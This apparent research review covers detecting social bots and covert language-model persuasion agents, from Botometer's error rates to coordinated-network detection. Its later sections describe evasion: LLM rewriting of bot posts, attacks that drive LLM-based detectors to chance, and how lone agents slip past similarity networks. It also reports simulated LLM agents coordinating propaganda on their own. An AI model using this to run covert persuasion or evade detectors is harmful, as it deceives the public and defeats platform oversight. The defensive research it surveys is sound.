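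The suspicion has continued since the old detectors fell out of use. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centres of the Russian company Yandex, widely shared posts claimed that supposedly Russian-run accounts supporting Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump and Reform UK had gone quiet. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, examined six of these posts in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. Together they had 6.3 million views. The chart most often offered as proof showed traffic from Yandex's web crawlers, which have nothing to do with social media accounts. Graphika counted 40,365 posts by AfD-related accounts on the Sunday after the strikes began, compared with 42,040 a week earlier, a 4 percent drop that was well within the usual variation. The claimed silence never happened, though this does not rule out the presence of Russian-run accounts.

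### The dispute over Twitter's bot share

The base rate of bots on Twitter came into dispute in 2022, after Elon Musk agreed to buy the company for $44 billion. Twitter said that bots made up less than 5 percent of its monetizable daily users, those to whom it could show advertisements. On 13 May Musk tweeted that the deal was on hold until he had details behind that figure, and four days later he suggested that the share might be far above 20 percent. The best-known academic estimate, by Varol and colleagues, was 9 to 15 percent.

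Part of the gap comes from counting different groups of accounts. Varol and colleagues looked at English-language accounts that tweeted often, while Twitter's figure covered daily users, many of whom only read. Bots that post all day make up a larger share of frequent tweeters than of daily users.

Errors in classification could produce the rest. The share of accounts that a detector flags is

share flagged = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

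If 5 percent of accounts were bots, the detector from the earlier example, with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, would flag 9.25 percent of accounts, which is inside the academic range. If 15 percent were bots, Botometer with the strict threshold would flag about 5 percent, at the error rates that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured. Either side could therefore have arrived at its number even if the other side's number was correct.

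Gallwitz and Kreil go further and call such estimates circular. Choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common bots are, they argue, so researchers get back whatever share they expected. Among the followers of the German parties, moving the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the supposed share of bots from 52 to 67 percent. Their criticism is right about studies that simply count the accounts above a threshold, but the circle can be broken by rearranging the formula:

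base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If a detector with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate flags 10 percent of accounts, the corrected estimate of the share that are bots is 5.9 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. It would be 8 percent if the false positive rate were 3 percent, and 2.4 percent if the false positive rate were 8 percent. Researchers would have to measure the error rates on the population they study, by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts, because rates from a benchmark do not carry over.

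Nobody outside Twitter could do this for its daily users, since the company did not publish who they were or how it judged them. The question was still unanswered when Musk completed the purchase in October 2022. Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026) reports that a San Francisco jury found in March 2026 that Musk had defrauded Twitter's investors, and that a federal judge refused in July to set the verdict aside. *美法官駁回馬斯克上訴 維持推特投資人詐欺判決* (方, 2026) reports that the judge upheld the finding on the tweet of 13 May but agreed with Musk that the "20 percent" tweet had caused investors no loss, because the market had not reacted to it. The case was about whether Musk had misled investors, so it did not establish how many bots there were.

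### The defenders' reply

Cresci and colleagues wrote their paper on misconceptions largely in reply to Hays and colleagues and to Gallwitz and Kreil. Cresci's group has a stake in the dispute, because four of its six members created the "earthquake" collection and the other two helped develop Botometer.

Hays and colleagues use trivial rules only to show what the collections contain. Their critics object that a trivial rule fitted to one collection will naturally look good beside a general detector on that same collection, and that this is little evidence about the general detector. The complaint would be fair if anyone had proposed the rule as a detector, but Hays and colleagues explicitly say that they do not.

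The reply's more interesting argument is that biased collections are unavoidable, because the members of a botnet resemble each other and any set of known bots will therefore have some telltale trait. This seems right about bots. If so, better research practice cannot remove the bias on the bot side, which is bad news for detection. But the argument cannot explain the word "earthquake" or the verification badge, which were traits of the human accounts and resulted from researchers' choices. A team can avoid that kind of flaw by drawing its humans and its bots from the same conversations.

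Cresci and colleagues fault Gallwitz and Kreil for publishing no labelling rubric and for treating accounts that cross-post automatically from other apps as human, although Botometer's definition of a bot covers partial automation. The complaint is justified, but it affects few accounts. In the sample of party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil mention about eight that had posted through Facebook, Instagram or a game. Counting all of these as bots would raise the precision from zero to about 7 percent. Cresci and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that public figures do not represent ordinary users because staff often run their accounts, but the hand checks of flagged accounts do not depend on public figures.

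They also reject the claim that nobody had systematically evaluated detectors in realistic conditions, since most detectors have been tested on labelled datasets. This does not answer the criticism, because critics doubt that labelled datasets resemble real conditions. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that performance on known accounts is only a proxy for performance on unknown ones.

The reply does succeed against the sweeping conclusions. Gallwitz and Kreil call the entire field fundamentally flawed after testing one tool. Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled accounts, and neither paper examined methods that look for groups of similar accounts without such labels. Cresci and colleagues also list cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified, or later took down accounts that matched published findings. These cases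 show that some studies found real bots, but not how many innocent accounts the same methods flagged, so they do not resolve the precision problem.

The two sides end up agreeing on more than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and that no technical advance has reduced the threat from malicious bots for long. They tell researchers to check a sample of any detector's output by hand, try several thresholds and share the labelled accounts. Studies that reported the share of accounts above a single Botometer threshold mostly did none of these things, and their numbers should carry little weight.

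### Building a detector for language-model agents

Researchers training a detector for covert persuasion agents have fewer verified examples than the social bot researchers had, and those examples come from a handful of operations. Cresci and colleagues note that bots powered by language models already evade existing detectors, so researchers cannot rely on those detectors to collect more examples.

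A small set of examples makes it easy to repeat the "earthquake" mistake. Suppose investigators had found most of the known agents because they accidentally posted a chatbot's refusal message. A classifier could score almost perfectly on those accounts by detecting these messages, but it would miss the agents of every operator who filtered them out. Similarly, if the agents came from political arguments in 2026 and the human accounts from a benchmark collected in early 2022, the classifier might learn to recognise recent topics instead of agents. A more informative test would hold out one whole operation at a time from training and use human accounts from the same forums and weeks as the agents.

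Hand labelling would probably be less reliable for persuasion agents than it was for spam, because these agents take positions, often political ones, and annotators are most inclined to see bots among accounts that argue against their own views. Researchers can be sure of the labels if they build the agents themselves, but a detector trained on those agents may learn the behaviour of one laboratory's agents, just as early versions of Botometer learned the behaviour of bots that followed honeypots.

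These problems would matter more if covert agents were rare. If one account in 1,000 were a covert persuasion agent, and a detector had 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, fewer than 2 percent of the accounts it flagged would be agents. For half of the flagged accounts to be agents, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would require testing around 3,300 accounts known to be human without a single false alarm.

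## How bot operators adapted to detectors

A detector that works well on today's accounts can become less accurate once a platform acts on its results. Suppose 80 of an operator's 100 bots post every ten minutes and the other 20 post irregularly. A detector that looks for regular posting catches the 80, and the platform removes them. The same detector now catches none of the remaining 20, although no account has changed its behaviour. If the operator returns with new bots, it has good reason to copy the ones that survived, so the next 100 may all post irregularly.

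### Selection and drift

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla divide this cycle into four phases. In the first, nobody has noticed the attack. In the second, the platform has noticed it and is preparing a response. In the third, the response works, and in the fourth, the attacker has realised this and is changing tactics. The platform tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, so speed can matter more than accuracy. The engineers would rather respond today with a 2 percent false positive rate, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1 percent rate, when it affects 100,000.

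Most machine learning does not face this problem. Search engine users, for example, want the engine to learn what they are looking for, but spammers do not want a filter to learn what spam looks like.

Detectors also lose accuracy through drift, in which behaviour or data change for reasons unrelated to detection, such as users taking up new topics or a platform ceasing to release a piece of data. In their paper on misconceptions, Cresci and colleagues use "model drift" for any mismatch between a detector's training data and the data it is later used on, which covers both drift and selection. The two are worth separating because they need different remedies. Retraining on recent accounts can correct for drift, but under selection each successful retraining gives operators a reason to change again.

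A detector's accuracy can fall even when bot operators change nothing, so a decline alone does not establish the cause. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) used language models to classify accounts from an old benchmark and repeated the test about six months later. One model's accuracy fell from 91 to 85 percent and another's from 89 to 79 percent. Orenstein and Birman suspect that updates to the models caused the declines. Better evidence of selection would be that the signals a platform uses to remove accounts become less useful for detection while other signals remain as useful as before.

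For a detector to select for bots that evade it, detection must also have consequences for the accounts it flags. Botometer only scored accounts, so most of the selection pressure on Twitter's bots probably came from Twitter's enforcement.

### The "paradigm shift" in spambots

By 2013 there were signs that spammers had adapted. For *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, Yang, Harkreader and Gu collected nearly 500,000 Twitter accounts and identified 2,060 spammers by the malicious links they posted. Four published detectors missed between about 25 and 40 percent of them. The missed accounts tended to have more followers, or more ordinary tweets among the spam, than the spammers the detectors were designed to catch. A new classifier designed to account for these changes caught 85 percent.

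In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) tried that classifier and other tools on bots that looked much more like people. They studied three groups of these bots, which they called social spambots. The first was 991 accounts that a marketing firm ran for a mayoral candidate in Rome. These accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations, songs or videos a day. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. The other groups promoted a mobile app and products on Amazon.

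Twitter had removed very few of these accounts. In each group, between 95 and 99.6 percent were still active years after their creation, compared with 96.5 percent of genuine accounts. By contrast, Twitter had suspended 73 percent of a set of purchased fake followers and 99 percent of a group that spammed scam links.

The researchers also paid 247 people to classify accounts. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided its label. These annotators recognised 91 percent of traditional spambots but only 24 percent of social spambots. Part of this gap arose because annotators first had to pass a test that included traditional spambots but no social ones, so the researchers kept only people who were good at spotting the older kind.

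The table shows how each method did on two of the groups, mixed with genuine accounts. The false positive rates are for the test with the political bots.

| Method | Political bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own suspensions | 9% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Human annotators | 8% | 8% | 51% |
| Botometer | 21% | 8% | 95% |
| Classifier by Yang and colleagues | 17% | 14% | 41% |
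| Clustering by account and tweet features (Miller) | 36% | 30% | 31% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets (Ahmed) | 94% | 6% | 94% |
| Comparing sequences of actions (Cresci) | 97% | 2% | 86% |

The annotators flagged political bots and humans at the same rate, so they did no better than chance. The classifier built to catch evolved spammers caught 17 percent of the political bots, a fifth of its rate on its own data. The two methods that worked on both groups compare accounts with each other. Miller's method also groups similar accounts, but this was not enough because it relies mainly on the text of tweets, and these bots mostly posted harmless text.

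The two group methods succeeded, but the team had confirmed which accounts were social spambots by comparing them and looking for common behaviour, so the test contained only bots that comparison could reveal. Ahmed's method also put every account into one cluster at first, and worked only after the team replaced its clustering step.

"Paradigm shift" also suggests a cleaner break than the data show. The Amazon bots date from 2011 on average, earlier than the scam-link spammers, which date from 2014 and which Twitter caught almost completely. Botometer caught nearly all the Amazon bots, and 89 percent of one group of traditional spambots from 2009 had survived on Twitter. The study is good evidence that some operators had built bots that existing methods missed, but crude bots remained in use.

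Other work describes three main changes in how operators obtain and run accounts:

- Profiles became more human-looking, and some bots copied a real user's name, biography and pictures with only small changes, as Yang and colleagues reported in 2019.
- Some operators ran cyborgs, so that a person could step in when an account risked detection.
- Operators also began to use accounts with an existing past, which they had bought, stolen or kept from earlier campaigns.

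Hundreds of bots that posted about the 2017 French election had also been active in the 2016 American election, which led Yang and colleagues to suspect a black market in reusable political bots. *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, a 2025 literature review, describes the history as an arms race in which bots became better at imitating people, which made detectors less accurate and prompted researchers to develop new ones.

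### Tests on accounts altered to avoid detection

Historical comparisons cannot isolate the effect of adaptation, because topics, platforms and detectors also changed. Some researchers therefore alter accounts and measure how much a detector's accuracy falls.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues simulated many generations of bots. In each generation, they kept the bots whose behaviour as a group most resembled that of 3,474 genuine accounts. They then tested the detection method that compares sequences of actions, which had been the most successful on the political bots two years earlier. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 on ordinary social spambots to 0.30 on the simulated bots, and its recall fell from 86 to 21 percent.

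However, the simulated bots switched between actions almost at random, while people have habits, such as tweeting much more often than they reply. A detector could exploit this new weakness, at least until operators corrected it. The experiment did not test whether bots that behaved this way could still promote anything.

The first bots that ran on language models were only slightly harder for existing detectors to identify. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reported that these bots lowered F1 by 0.05 and 0.03 for two detectors that use account features.

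Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, tested language models both for detecting bots and for helping bots evade detection. For detection, they used models to classify an account separately by its profile data, posts and links, then combined the results by vote. The best version used ChatGPT after further training on only 1,000 labelled accounts. It reached an F1 of 91.5 on TwiBot-20, compared with 89.1 for the best existing detector, and 79.2 on TwiBot-22, compared with 72.6.

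The researchers then used language models to alter the posts of TwiBot-20's bots, the accounts those bots followed, or both. On average across these alterations, accuracy fell by 10.9 and 7.7 percent for two existing detectors and by 2.3 percent for the language-model detector. These are relative declines, or about 8, 6 and 2 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 29.6 percent is also a relative decline and describes the worst single case, in which BotRGCN's F1 fell from 76.6 to 53.9.

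BotRGCN, which classifies an account partly from its links to other accounts, lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when only a bot's posts changed, and up to 14 points when only the accounts it followed changed. An operator decides whom a bot follows, so these links are easier to manipulate than links that depend on other people.

The language-model detector's small loss does not mean that such detectors are generally robust. Orenstein and Birman took smaller models with publicly available weights and, without training them further, had them classify 2,000 TwiBot-20 accounts, half of them bots. After language models rewrote the bots' posts, accuracy fell from 91 percent to 81–89 percent for the strongest detector, a Llama model, and from 89 percent to 57–64 percent for Gemma, depending on the kind of rewriting. Attacks aimed at the detecting model itself lowered the accuracy of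 both to 42–57 percent, where guessing would score 50. Older classifiers lack this particular vulnerability because they do not follow written instructions.

A defence that combined several models kept accuracy at about 86 percent under attack, with a false positive rate of about 13 percent. If half the accounts in the sample were bots, these figures imply that it caught about 85 percent of them. In a population where only 5 percent of accounts were bots, the same error rates would mean that about three quarters of the accounts it flagged were genuine.

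All these tests probably overstate the loss in detection in one respect, because the detectors could not learn from the altered accounts, as a platform's detector eventually would. But they probably also understate it, because the researchers altered existing bots, whereas an operator can design new accounts from the start and keep the ones that escape detection.

### What each signal costs to fake

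Designers usually choose the classifier features that most improve accuracy, but Stein and colleagues also considered how hard each one would be for an attacker to change. When phishers began to vary their wording, Facebook turned to features such as network addresses, which forced the phishers to send their traffic through other people's computers. Ten years later, in *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues also listed features that resist manipulation among the requirements for Facebook's classifiers.

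Many of the features researchers used did not meet that standard. Yang, Harkreader and Gu rated 24 of them on how well each would withstand evasion, and rated 16 low, four medium and four high.

The table ranks signals roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. The ranking combines the evidence above with judgement, since none of these studies directly measured how hard each signal is to fake.

| Signal | What an operator needs | Have language models lowered the cost? |
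|---|---|---|
| Name, biography and other profile fields | Plausible text and pictures | Yes |
| Wording of posts | Varied, fluent text | Yes, greatly |
| Accounts followed | Plausible choices | Somewhat |
| Long conversations | Formerly, a person's time | Yes, greatly |
| Account age and history | Time, or an aged or stolen account | Not for age; new posts are cheaper to write |
| Relationships with real people | Other people's cooperation | Partly |
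| Separate devices and network connections | Equipment or rented access | No |

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* compares features from the easy-to-fake and hard-to-fake ends of this ranking on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only text had an AUC of 0.84 on the original accounts, which fell to 0.79 when the author changed the bots' tweets to match superficial features of human ones. In a harsher test that changed the text measurements directly, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier that used account age, follower counts and similar data was essentially unaffected.

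That last result was inevitable because the tests changed only text. The second classifier's AUC of 0.98 in cross-validation was also partly due to the choice of accounts. Verified users made up 46 percent of the humans and 1 percent of the bots, so the classifier was partly separating prominent people from obscure accounts. The comparison supports the modest claim that rewriting posts does not change an account's past.

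Operators can still obtain accounts with a history by ageing, buying or stealing them. A thousand accounts can age at the same time, so waiting delays a campaign but adds little to the cost of each account, though the platform may remove some before they are useful. Buying aged accounts avoids the delay, and their price limits how much protection account age can give. A stolen account has real friends as well as a history, and Stein and colleagues noted that attackers used stolen accounts more carefully than fake ones because they were worth more. To catch a stolen account, a detector would have to pick up a sudden change in its behaviour.

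A platform that relies heavily on hard-to-fake signals such as account age and number of friends will also wrongly flag more newcomers, because new users, like new bots, have young accounts and few friends.

The evidence on whether bots can fake relationships is less settled. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that graph-based detectors reached an F1 of 60 to 70 percent on simulated language-model bots with realistic networks, compared with 85 to 95 percent on older datasets. This shows that software can produce a convincing pattern of links, but the simulation did not test whether real people would accept links from bots.

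Covert persuasion agents may overcome this obstacle more easily than spammers could. A spambot that posts links has little to offer potential followers, so it often has to buy followers or use other fake accounts. An agent that holds good conversations gives people a reason to reply and follow it, and may build real relationships as a result. It may also need fewer accounts than a spam campaign, in which case its operator can afford to buy aged accounts and run each on a separate device.

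## Finding groups of accounts that act together

An operator can fairly easily make one bot look ordinary, but has a harder time making hundreds of accounts serve the same campaign without resembling each other. In the 2017 test on social spambots, the two methods that caught most of the political bots compared accounts with one another, and researchers have since put much of their effort into finding groups.

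Some tactics are visible only across a group of accounts. A single account changing its name is unremarkable, but in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) found 23 accounts that took the same name within five days. Another six accounts rotated seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect donations from both sides.

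Group methods also don't need labelled bots to learn from, so they can find an operation that looks unlike any earlier one. They instead assume that genuine users behave with some individuality, and that a group of accounts without it may be coordinated. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes this assumption as central to the field.

### How a similarity network works

Pacheco and colleagues start with a guess about what a campaign's accounts would have in common. Their method then builds a similarity network, a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike than independent users' would be:

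1. Choose a trace, such as the links that accounts post, the posts they reshare, the order of their hashtags or the times at which they post.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare, and describe each remaining account by a list of numbers, one for each item (for example, how often it posted each link).
3. Reduce the weight of items that many accounts share.
4. Compute the similarity of every pair of accounts.
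5. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
6. Read off the clusters, which are the sets of accounts that remain connected.

The usual measure in step 4 is cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of item i for accounts A and B. The result is 1 if both accounts share the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they share no items.

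Suppose accounts A, B and C each post five links, all with equal weight. A and B have four links in common, so their similarity is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. C has one link in common with each of them, which gives 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 joins A and B and leaves C out. If a fourth account had a similarity of 0.8 with B but only 0.6 with A, it would still enter the cluster through B.

The weighting in step 3 can reverse this result. TF-IDF, a common scheme, multiplies each count by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 of them posted gets a weight of 0.69, and a link that 10 posted gets 4.61. If the four links that A and B share are popular news stories and each account's fifth link is rare, their similarity falls from 0.8 to about 0.08. If the four shared links are rare and each account's fifth is popular,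 it rises to 0.99.

Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to five traces on Twitter:

| Trace | Setting | What the clusters contained |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Accounts that people had checked with Botometer | Accounts passing names around, some apparently for ransom |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Order of hashtags | 2018 US midterm elections | 1,809 accounts, including 404 that posted through one gun-control app |
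| Reshared posts | Syrian civil war | One cluster supporting the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, and one attacking them |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Accounts talking up coins, along with much unrelated spam |

Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5 percent of links for reshared posts and posting times. Such a cut-off always leaves some links, even in data without any campaign. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) replaces it with a statistical test, which Pacheco and colleagues had suggested as future work. The test repeatedly shuffles which accounts shared which items and records how often a similarity as high as the observed one arises. This separates real overlap from the overlap that popular items and active accounts would produce anyway. A significant result shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and accounts that share an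 enthusiasm would also pass the test.

SynchroTrap, a similar method from 2014, matches actions within time windows and groups accounts that do the same things at about the same times. Repetition matters because strangers often post the same link within minutes of each other once, but are unlikely to do so repeatedly, as *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) explains in discussing a similar technique. Speed alone can mislead. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) found that about one in ten forwards among public Telegram channels on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran came within two minutes of the original post.

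Sybil detection, another related method, uses the ties between accounts instead of their actions. A Sybil is one of many false identities that a single person controls. An operator can easily connect a thousand fake accounts to each other, but each tie to a real account usually needs a real person's cooperation. The fakes should therefore have many ties among themselves and few to real accounts. A program that starts from accounts known to be genuine and follows ties at random will then seldom reach the fakes. The method works less well against agents that build relationships with real people.

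### Accuracy on known state operations

Pacheco and colleagues had to judge most of their clusters by inspection, but Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) had labels to test against in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*. They used 49 million tweets from 9,663 accounts that Twitter had attributed to operations from China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. They compared these accounts with about 159,000 other users who had tweeted with the same hashtags at the same times.

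They first tested the usual approach, which keeps only the strongest links, with the thresholds that earlier studies had chosen and then with the thresholds that worked best on these data. The table gives the average AUC:

| Trace | Earlier thresholds | Best thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Resharing the same accounts within seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Resharing the same posts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Posting the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
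| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Earlier researchers had set strict thresholds to avoid accusing innocent users, so they missed most of the operators' accounts. With those thresholds, most traces were only slightly better than guessing. Similar text was the weakest trace, even though these operations predate ChatGPT.

The operations also left different traces. The network of shared links included 94 percent of the Russian accounts but only 44 percent of the Cuban ones, while the network of reshared posts included 94 percent of the Cuban accounts and 58 percent of the Chinese ones. Luceri and colleagues therefore merged the five networks, linking two accounts if any trace linked them. The merged network included between 84 and 97 percent of each operation's accounts. The rest did not resemble any other account on any of the five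 traces, so methods that rely on these links could not find them.

The team then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account that resembles many others that also resemble many others. This picks out accounts that a threshold on single links would discard because their similarities, though numerous, are weak. On the merged network, the average AUC rose to 0.83. A random forest trained on each account's position in the network did better. With all the countries combined, its precision was 95 percent and its recall 70 percent.

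These are much better results than account classifiers achieved on unfamiliar bots, but three features of the test may flatter them:

- The data contain about 5,100 tweets per operator account and only about 80 per ordinary user. An account that tweets more has more chances to resemble someone, so centrality may partly measure activity.
- Twitter did not reveal how it had identified the operations. If it looked for similar behaviour, the test contains mainly the accounts that such methods can find.
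- Nearly 6 percent of the accounts belonged to operations. The reported precision and recall then imply a false positive rate of about 0.2 percent. If operations ran one account in 1,000, the same error rates would give a precision of about 24 percent.

### Fans, activists and people who read the same news

A similarity network cannot determine whether coordinated accounts are deceiving anyone about their aim. The analysis linked 404 accounts that posted through Backfire Trump, a gun-control app that automatically tweeted from them at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. These accounts were coordinated, but if their owners had signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws, they were not deceiving anyone about their aim. The same analysis also linked two accounts that had promoted an animal-welfare group's list of endorsed candidates.

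Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal intent. They measured its precision by hand for three of the traces, but counted an account as correctly found if it was coordinated for any reason, including activism. A platform therefore cannot tell from the precision figures how many flagged accounts deserve removal.

People can also act alike without an organiser. Share buttons on news sites produce identical posts, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists viral trends, memes and hashtag cascades as further causes. In an earlier paper by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), posts on the Reddit forum r/CredibleDefense were sometimes unusually similar because members use the same specialist vocabulary. The paper concludes that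 one threshold cannot serve both Reddit and Telegram.

### Which traces survive rewording

With a language model, an operator can word every message differently at almost no cost. To measure how much this helps the operator, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added artificial campaigns to their copy of real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and a language model wrote all their posts. Each channel had ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four that pushed a fictional story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor.

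| What the detector compares | AUC in favourable conditions | AUC in unfavourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (paraphrased posts) |
| Links | 1.00 (shared link) | No better than guessing (no link) |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Words | 0.86–0.93 (paraphrases with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague stories without such names) |
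| Meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one campaign post a day) |

Rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link defeated three of the five detectors. The detector that compared meaning held up best. It turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its content and looks for posts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 within six hours. Because it places a Russian translation close to the English original, it found campaigns in two languages as easily as campaigns in one.

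This seems to contradict the finding that similar text worked poorly on the state operations, but the two teams counted differently, which may explain the difference. Luceri and colleagues linked two accounts after a single pair of similar tweets, which ordinary users produce by accident. Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted all the similar pairs and adjusted for how much each channel posts, so a channel stood out only if a large part of its output resembled other channels' posts.

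Even this detector did worse when the campaign posted less often. When each of ten channels pushed a vague story once a day, at most about one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. In the hardest version, each channel also restated the claim in its own voice. To catch eight of those ten channels, the detector had to flag about 32 of the 195 genuine ones (16.6 percent), so only one flagged channel in five would belong to the campaign.

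The false positives were spread unevenly across political groups. They included 30 percent of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates probably differ because some communities relay the same few sources and so resemble a campaign.

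Which traces an operator can avoid depends on the campaign's purpose. To send readers to a website, its accounts have to post the link, and to make a hashtag trend, they have to repeat it. Better wording does not hide the link or the hashtag. A campaign meant only to change minds in conversation needs neither, so the remaining traces are its common message, its choice of audience and its timing. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts already varied their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

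The common message might also become harder to recognise if agents chose a different argument for each listener. The Telegram campaigns always repeated a claim, so they do not show how well comparing meaning would work against agents that argue for a policy by citing its cost to one person and its fairness to another.

### Simulated and real groups of agents

Orders to reshare particular posts are one source of similarity between bots. Language-model agents can choose their own actions, so researchers at the University of Southern California tested whether they would still behave alike. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a network like X with 50 agents. Ten were operators with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics.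 The operators had one of three levels of knowledge:

| Measure | Knew only the goal | Also knew their teammates | Also planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reshared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The researchers emphasise that knowing the teammates produced almost as much coordination as regular meetings and votes on strategy. The column for agents that knew only the goal is more informative for detection. These agents did not know who else was working for the campaign, yet they reshared each other's posts and wrote much more alike than ordinary agents did. Keeping agents from communicating would therefore not necessarily remove these traces, because a common goal can produce them.

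However, the operators had no instructions to avoid detection, and their common hashtag made it easy for them to find and imitate each other. The team also did not test a detector. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results, so the pattern is less likely to have come from the small size of the network.

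Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, simulated 45,745 agents arguing about a fictional song contest and compared the agents' 77,037 tweets with data on about 200 million X users. The generated tweets averaged 1.93 hashtags, compared with about 0.5 for real bots and humans, and contained almost no emotional or abusive words. The agents' interactions formed star-shaped clusters, as real bots' often do, but measures such as the average number of connections did not match.

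Those differences are a poor guide to finding real agents. The simulation's rules, not the language model, determined who interacted with whom, and when Ng and Carley changed the rules, the network's shape changed. Giving the model example tweets raised its use of abusive words to a realistic level, though its use of emotional words remained well below a realistic level. An operator could make similar adjustments.

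Simulations in which a language model also plays the public can make campaigns harder to detect than they would be on a real platform. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated some of their tests inside a simulated Telegram, where a single model wrote for nearly all the ordinary channels. The AUC of the detector that compared meaning fell from 1.00 to about 0.6 for a campaign of paraphrased posts, mainly because the ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones. If many real users come to write with the same few models, campaigns on real platforms might become harder to detect for the same reason.

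In some runs the simulated channels could read the campaign's posts, and between 10 and 15 of them repeated its story in their own words. The detector wrongly flagged several of these as part of the campaign. A campaign that persuades people makes them resemble its own accounts, so a detector may flag some of the people it was meant to protect.

The same caution applies to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulator. It ran campaigns through ten phases, from studying the audience to a final evaluation, with a hidden manager program guiding the operators. The largest run had 100,000 simulated civilians and 10,000 operators. The simulator records which accounts are operators and what each civilian saw, so it could supply the ground truth that real platforms lack. The team has used it to measure shifts in simulated opinion and has not yet tested detectors on it.

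*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents with a common operator on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents. The signs it used were duplicate posts, matching activity times, numbered variants of one name and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7 percent) showed at least one of these signs. Agents on Moltbook have little reason to hide that they are machines, and nobody confirmed who ran them. The result suggests that careless operators leave crude traces, but it provides little evidence about operators who try to avoid leaving them.

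### An agent that works alone

Detectors build a similarity network by comparing accounts in pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might reveal coordination, two agents form one, and a single agent forms none. Pacheco and colleagues remove accounts without links before looking for clusters, because those accounts show no evidence of coordination. That step would remove a lone persuasion agent, however deceptive it was.

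Very small groups can disappear even earlier. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a recent application of the method, ignores any item that fewer than five accounts used. If four agents shared a link that nobody else posted, the program would discard the link before comparing the accounts. This rule reduces noise and computing time, and it does little harm when the target is a network of hundreds of accounts trying to make a topic trend. It matters more when a few agents can each hold long conversations.

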